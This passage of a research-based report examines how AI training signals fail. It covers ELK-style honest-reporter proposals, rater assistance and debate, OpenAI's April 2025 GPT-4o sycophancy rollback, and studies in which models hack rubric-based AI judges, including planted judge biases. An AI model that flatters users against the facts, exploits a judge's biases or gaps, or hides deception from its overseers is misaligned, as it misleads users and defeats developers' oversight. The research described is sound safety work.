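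Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to add cases that would separate the two. One person could secretly tamper with the vault and supply the labels, knowing what an observer would miss. But a reporter could still pass by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would miss any others. AI assistants could help people understand more and so label harder cases. But even with honest assistants, the vault's AI might learn things from data that people and their assistants could not work out with reasonable effort. Developers could also search for whatever new understanding of the world best predicts the footage and have people adopt it. But that understanding might not include anything recognisable as a diamond, and then people could not use it to label the footage.

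Another proposal is to penalise complexity, which might favour the direct translator because the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But if the AI's model of the world is enormous, translating it could be more complex than imitating a person. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could overcome it. Developers could also look for inconsistencies, such as a reporter that describes a theft when a person could see it but not in an almost identical case where a person couldn't, though a more capable dishonest reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent.

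Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however capable the AI becomes, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible counterexample. A rejected method might still work on actual models. Wen and colleagues tried a related approach, a probe, which is a small network trained to detect wrongdoing from a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a probe scored 99.3% at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, where guessing would score 50%. On programs from the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. But that model may not have internally represented its programs as wrong, in which case the probe had nothing to detect.

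### Helping raters with AI

Other researchers give raters an AI assistant to help them catch more mistakes, but raters may also adopt the assistant's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a fact-checking assistant on items where the AI was less confident and did significantly worse than people working alone. It set out three possible results: the assistant might mislead raters, its search results and verified quotations might help them even when its conclusion was wrong, or raters might recognise that the assistant was weak on these items and ignore it.

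The largest comparison so far found that raters often followed the model when it was wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The most common answer among three unaided raters was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet. The raters and Sonnet often erred on different items, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

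Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers.

| Raters' accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, Sonnet's suggested answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
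| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because raters improved on items the model got right but did much worse on those it got wrong. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that raters were now correcting far fewer of the model's mistakes. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was correct, raters picked the correct one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another.

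These comparisons are observational, so they do not establish that the assistance caused the whole drop. The assistants also could not search the web, whereas the comparison models could on two of the datasets. The assistance helped on some tasks, and both kinds raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness. Shi and colleagues also tried keeping the raters' and the model's answers separate and choosing between them by confidence. Even the best selection rule for each of the 260 configurations was, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sets of answers.

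Debate gives the rater two opposing advisers, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for a correct or an incorrect answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two groups started ten points apart, so part of the difference in improvement may reflect who was in each group. Their final scores differ by only about nine points.

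Debate helped less capable AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which short debates had not helped people answer questions from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues used. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but it did not consistently improve on judges answering alone when everyone had the same information.

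This experiment did not train the debaters on the judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train models on the verdicts of AI judges. In one, debate reduced the exploitation of flaws in the reward, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training on a weaker judge's verdicts improved the debaters' mathematical reasoning, but they also learned to exploit the judge.

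## User ratings and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

The raters in the reading experiment approved wrong answers because they lacked the time to check them. Chatbot users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down don't have that problem, because they know whether they liked an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI added these clicks to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

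OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, which means agreeing with people or praising them when the facts don't warrant it. User ratings were intended to measure whether an answer helped users, but they measured whether users liked it at that moment.

### Adding thumbs-up data to the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) says that the company trains ChatGPT updates with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had reason to think this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

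Adding a reward signal can change which answers score highest even if the existing signals stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user ratings carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI has not published its weights, but it believes the update weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

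The update also changed how the model used memories of a user and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

### The checks before launch

OpenAI put the new model through four kinds of review.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
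| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Trial with a small share of users (A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

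None of OpenAI's formal evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the company had not told its expert testers to look for it. OpenAI later admitted missing the problem despite having "what we thought were all the right ingredients in place".

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described much of how OpenAI made the decision, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the user trial, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

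The company's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". One member said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. This warning was more specific than the one in OpenAI's own report, which mentions testers' concern about tone and style. OpenAI launched HH anyway and later explained that it had relied on the positive signals from users in the trial.

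Those signals could not have exposed the fault, because training had rewarded the model partly for earning users' approval and the trial then measured that same approval. The two results agreed just as COMPAS would agree with another risk score based on arrests. Choosing among candidate models by user approval would also tend to favour the most flattering one, even if none had been trained on thumbs-up clicks.

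People may return to a chatbot each day because it flatters them, so daily return may not be a separate measure from user ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but even so, heavy use is weak evidence that a chatbot is good for its users.

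The expert testers were right on this occasion. We don't know how often testers have had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well, so we can't infer from this case how much weight such a warning deserves in general. OpenAI's failure to measure sycophancy is harder to excuse. OpenAI had named the behaviour in its guidelines, and its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

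### The rollback and the diagnosis

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was giving them unearned praise. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

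In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH similarly found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI, and the journalists' account of it also relies on people at the company. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the user ratings. OpenAI also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later work makes it plausible that memory contributed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that adding a matching profile of the user just before a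 question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

The version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries include GG among them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The April ratings cannot explain GG's behaviour, but earlier ones might, because OpenAI's first statement describes user ratings as a regular part of how it trains its models.

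### Higher ratings for advice that did harm

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the other changes in a software update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

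Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with analysis plans fixed in advance, on 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The first also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or an unflattering model over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows the effect of the flattering version compared with the unflattering one.

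| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the advice, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% | +0.46 |

Repair meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received unflattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice. Yet people rated the flattering advice about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted its source more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company choosing between the two versions by user ratings or expected repeat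 use would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise.

Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many mistook agreement for an impartial verdict and were not simply rating comfort highly because they wanted it. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, ratings were a poor guide to the advice's effect. People rated advice lower if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

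The experiments have some weaknesses as a measure of harm. They compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be at fault, but their verdict reflects one community's norms. All the participants lived in the United States, and the main results concern what people said they would do. Cheng and colleagues also did not train a model on the ratings, so their results show which kind of response users rated higher, but not how much training on those ratings would change a model's behaviour.

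### How widely people reward agreement

People do not always prefer to be agreed with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used a language model to grade how strongly each response in three sets of human preference data validated the user. The model also judged whether the user's claim was valid, since it is not a fault to agree with someone who is right. On LMArena, where voters ask their own questions, the preferred answer was more validating in 28.4% of comparisons, less validating in 19.8%, and equally validating in the rest. Much of that 8.6-point gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

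On LMArena, the gap rose to 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. For the same kind of claims, it was 3.4 and −2.3 points in the two datasets built from recruited annotators' choices. The LMArena gap was also about twice as large for high-stakes questions as for low-stakes ones.

Someone who asks a chatbot about their own quarrel has a greater stake in the answer than a person hired to compare answers. A post on the AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. The usual safeguard requires only that raters be independent of one another, so it allows raters who have a stake in what they are rating. But the three datasets also differ in their subjects and instructions, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

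User ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude show a related pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations analysed. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up at above the usual rate. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and mostly could not observe what happened to the users, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

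### More users and cleaner records

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update, so OpenAI did not lack possible raters. More ratings would have estimated approval more precisely. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, participants rated the flattering model's quality 0.46 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.66. With a hundred times as many participants and the same average difference, the interval would have narrowed to about 0.44–0.48, but the ratings would still have favoured the model that made people less willing to repair a conflict.

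Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition under which raters' bias towards answers that endorse a user's false belief makes the learned reward favour agreement too. The condition concerns the preferences of the whole population of raters, so it can hold however many raters are sampled. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

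Suppose that a model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its answers, and that all those answers earn a reward 1 point higher than the corrections do. The share of answers that endorse the mistake after training is:

0.3e^β / (0.3e^β + 0.7)

With β at 1 the share is 54%, and with β at 2 it is 76%, so a modest preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. The effect is smaller if the model seldom endorses the mistake to begin with. With β at 2, a share of 1% rises only to about 7%. Rewards vary among real answers, and the direction of the shift can then change as β grows, because a few answers with very high rewards come to dominate. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the reward gap predicted which way the model's behaviour moved.

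Judging by the public evidence, better record-keeping would not have helped either. OpenAI has not described how it checked the clicks, so we can only partly judge the four safeguards. People ordinarily rate their own conversations in private, so they are unlikely to copy one another's ratings. OpenAI does not report asking anyone to rate an answer twice, so we do not know how reproducible individual clicks were. It also describes no audit against gold items, and it is hard to see what such an item would be, because the user is the best authority on whether they liked an answer. It does not mention lost or altered clicks. The model's shift toward the kind of answer users liked suggests that the clicks reached training intact, but OpenAI has released no provenance records to confirm this.

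The trial's users liked HH, but many of the people who wrote about it after the release hated it. The critics may have been an unrepresentative minority. Or people may enjoy one flattering answer but tire of flattery after a few days, which would fit OpenAI's remark that it had not allowed for how users' interactions change over time. In that case, a longer trial might have caught the problem, except among people who never tire of praise, but a larger trial of the same length probably would not have.

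### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

For its next main model, OpenAI changed the reward itself. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score in training, which in effect penalizes flattery. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard version scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI does not say there whether the scoring method used in training also produced the test results. If it did, some of the improvement could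 come from the model learning what that method overlooks.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the research group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend.

OpenAI also continued to collect users' reactions. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, not just whether someone liked an answer in the moment. It still looked at whether users came back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a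 memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

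## AI judges applying a written rubric

OpenAI's user ratings recorded whether people liked an answer, without a written standard for them to apply. A developer can instead write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and avoid, and have an AI judge, a language model used as a rater, check each answer against it. The judge applies the same wording to every answer, which removes much of the inconsistency that whim and fatigue cause in human ratings. But a judge can apply a rubric consistently and still fail to distinguish answers that differ in important ways, and the rubric itself can omit part of what makes an answer good.

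### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation. Each prompt has its own rubric, and each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge decides yes or no on every criterion. Ignoring the minus signs on the weights, the reward is:

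reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric assigns a weight of 5 to advising cold running water, 3 to explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 to recommending butter. An answer that recommends water and mentions neither doctors nor butter earns 5 points for the water and 2 for avoiding butter, out of a possible 10, so its reward is 0.7. Adding a sentence about when to see a doctor would raise the reward to 1.0. Adding an invented statistic would not lower it, because no criterion covers invented statistics.

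Unlike maths problems and programs, medical advice and essays have no answer keys or tests. For such open-ended work, a rubric and an AI judge are probably the most reproducible way to apply a standard. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists repeatability, efficiency and scale among the reasons evaluators replace human raters with AI judges. A developer can keep the judge's version, instructions and settings constant, which nobody can do with a panel of people. Anyone who doubts a score can also look up which criteria the judge credited.

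### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a stable verdict is only half of what a valid judge needs. They define two probabilities:

- Invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the quality at issue unchanged.
- Sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes that quality.

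Most earlier tests of AI judges measured only S, for example by padding or reformatting an answer, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass all of them.

S is how often a judge repeats its original verdict after an edit that preserves quality, and R is how often it switches its verdict after an edit that changes quality. Chen and colleagues prove that neither number constrains the other. No edit is of both kinds, so a judge can follow a separate rule for each, and any pair of values between 0 and 1 is possible. A judge that passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that switches after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging S and R would give each of them 0.5.

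The imaginary judge has to identify which kind of edit was made, so the proof does not describe how real judges behave. S and R may well be linked in a real judge, since one that reacts to small changes in wording will tend to have a lower S and a higher R. The proof still shows that a high S does not guarantee a high R, so a developer has to measure both.

### Scope and strength

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI judges react when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A claim can overreach in scope, by covering more cases, or in strength, by expressing more certainty about the cases it already covers. One of their examples is "The method may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope, while changing "may improve" to "improves" raises the strength.

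One language model wrote the edits and a model from another family screened them. Three annotators then read 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which sentence had been edited, and judged whether the second claimed more than the evidence supported. Any two of them agreed on about 85% of pairs. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators confirmed its intended effect and agreement on that type of edit reached 75%. This left 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged.

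Seven judges from seven companies graded the sentences. The researchers converted each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off chosen to keep S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the verdicts did not change after about 19 in 20 harmless edits, but also after two-thirds of the edits that made a claim overreach.

| Edit | Kind | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
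| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Single observation restated as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Conditions removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Change of register | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Change of format | Harmless | 2.9% |

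Sensitivity averaged 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, though one by only 0.003. The two groups overlap, since judges reacted to removed conditions, a strength edit, more often than to two of the scope edits. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues also found another way of grouping the edits that explained them slightly better. The evidence that judges react weakly to removed hedges is therefore stronger than the evidence for dividing the edits into scope and strength. If a chatbot trained on these verdicts deleted "may" from a claim, the verdict would change only about one time in five.

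The cut-offs guaranteed a high S, so the finding is how low R was at that level. R may be an underestimate, because some judges may have lowered their grade for an overreaching claim without crossing the cut-off. S may be too high, because it leaves out edits that add length. The annotators could not agree that these edits left the claim unchanged, partly because the model writing them had inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Most of the judges were also small, cheap models, and larger ones might do better. The abstract also reports that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the body lists that experiment as not yet measured.

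A reliability check would have rejected the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It had an R of 0.561, but when it graded the same sentences again, its agreement with its first grades was only 0.41. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 1.00 on that check and had an R of 0.408. Claude's grades had more possible cut-offs than Gemini's, and a finer scale makes exact repetition harder. Even so, a team that chose the most repeatable judge would have lost about a quarter of the available sensitivity.

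### Auditing judges against existing labels

Developers usually audit an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels. Chen and colleagues asked how many of those labels a program could recover without understanding the answers. They gave simple predictors only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and counts of hedging words, and used them to predict which of two answers was labeled better. Random guessing would be right half the time.

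| Label set | Labels recovered from surface form |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The paper describes this as 55% to 67% across five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and so has no pairs to compare. Surface features predicted very little of the variation in those ratings.

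RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers to try to prevent a bias towards long ones. As a result, the rule "choose the shorter answer" is right on 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench came closest to chance, probably because it includes every pair in three styles.

The audit shows that agreement rates in the sixties are weak evidence of a judge's validity, but Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that even high agreement with such labels is not evidence of it. A judge that matches 67% of MT-Bench's votes does no better than a program that reads only surface form, but one that matched 90% would have to be responding to something else as well. Surface features may also accompany real quality.

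An audit can also go wrong when its labels record one answer where several are reasonable. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, may depend on the culture it comes from. If raters must answer yes or no, those who find both reasonable have to pick one, and people and AI judges may pick differently. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge that scored best in the usual comparison with gold labels performed up to 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for ambiguity. They recommend letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

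### Auditing the rubric

Changing an AI judge's rubric changes what the judge measures. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that accepts returned electronics within 30 days. If the rubric covers only whether an answer is helpful, factual and clear, the judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that gives the limit as 60 days.

Roy and colleagues audit rubrics on four axes. Structural adequacy means that each criterion covers a single behaviour in concrete terms. Reliability means that different judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the rubric give similar results. Preference fit means that the rubric captures what people prefer, for example by helping a judge predict which of two answers people chose. Adversarial robustness means that answers violating the intent of a criterion do not earn high scores on it.

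The audit covered rubrics from six sources, five existing methods and the paper's own, and used four sets of human preferences. The table gives one or two measures for each axis except structure.

| Rubric source | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Winner changed on a rerun | Wrongly high scores | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
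| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 25.9% | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 34.6% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 68.7% |

No rubric source was best on every measure. Judges using Auto-Rubric agreed with one another least, yet they gave the fewest wrongly high scores and predicted human choices best. Judges using Inverse CAI agreed far more and gave the most wrongly high scores. Judges using AgentEval had high agreement and gave few wrongly high scores, so agreement did not reliably indicate either good or bad scoring. However, Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average in the dataset where Roy and colleagues checked. When rerun with the same rubric, the same AI judge changed its choice of winner in 14% to 38% of cases.

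The wrongly high scores come from a test with answers meant to exploit each criterion. A score counted as wrongly high if it was at least 7 out of 10 and a second model, which did not see the score, confirmed that the answer violated the criterion's intent. Roy and colleagues then reworded criteria in their own rubric, for instance to limit when a criterion applies or to state what should earn no credit. The rate of wrongly high scores fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges fell from 0.531 to 0.519. When they allowed agreement to fall further, to 0.488, the rate dropped to 29.9%. A team that chose among these versions by agreement alone would have kept the original rubric, which was the easiest to exploit.

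These repairs left the share of human choices predicted almost unchanged, at 64.9%. A different repair raised it to 68.6% by dropping criteria on which the preferred answer did not reliably score higher. The exact rates of wrongly high scores are uncertain because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations the second model reported. Roy and colleagues did not train a model on any of the rubrics, so their results do not show what a model would learn from the repaired version.

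### What training on rubrics did

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using rubric-based rewards from either a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers with the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

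With the weaker judge, the reward climbed steeply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

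The judges' typical mistakes were crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, treating something implied as stated, and accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

The rubric caused a separate problem. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. When the panel used the rubric, it chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged without the rubric, it chose the original on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, show what had changed:

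| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only about 9% went to checking whether claims were true or penalising content that should not be there. This is what Messick called construct underrepresentation, in which a measure leaves out part of the concept it is meant to measure. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should mention far more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain the model on rubrics with a different balance.

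Most of the usual safeguards would not have detected a problem with the stronger judge. An audit of its verdicts would have checked whether it applied the rubric much as the panel did, and it did. Its scores went into training with no reward model in between, so carry-forward held. Independence did not apply to a single judge, but evaluators from three companies all found the same pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues found the fault by removing the rubric and asking which answer was better.

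No people took part in that comparison, which weakens it. AI judges may dislike length more than a patient or doctor would, and conciseness fell the most. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain by the judges' preferences. The researchers also ran each training configuration only once.

### Planting a known bias

A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model has learned to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately added a bias to an ordinary AI judge, raising its score by 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. They describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, as in the T + B + e model.

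They tried four such biases on each of two datasets. In six of the eight training runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The model started exploiting the bias as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers, because ordinary training then reinforced both. In the remaining two runs the model never exploited the bias, perhaps because its answers seldom contained the feature. A judge's bias can therefore harm training only after the model produces something the bias rewards. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the experiment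 doesn't measure how quickly a model would start exploiting the smaller biases of an ordinary judge.

### Improving judges and rubrics

The stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment more than halved the fall in overall quality in both subjects. They also found a way to tell when training had stopped helping that takes little compute. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrank as the model learned what the rubric rewarded. Within each run, this measure correlated at 0.91 or more with the panel's scores and peaked at about the same time. But the panel used the rubric to produce those scores, so the measure can't detect something the rubric leaves out.

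Other researchers try to make the rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This may stop a model from tailoring its answers to the exact list, but it cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Dropout* checks for exploitation by regrading the answers with a stronger judge from another model family, but concedes that this judge "is not ground truth".

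### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using a judge from another company helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

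Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models of similar size or design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Random choice is a low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share an error, which would affect accurate models most. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than the models. But if a developer relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, a tempting wrong answer does as much harm as a shared flaw in the models.

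An AI judge marks a wrong answer correct when it makes the same error as the model it is grading, and it marks down a right answer when its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A model trained on such a judge's scores could lose reward for correct answers once it became more accurate than the judge.

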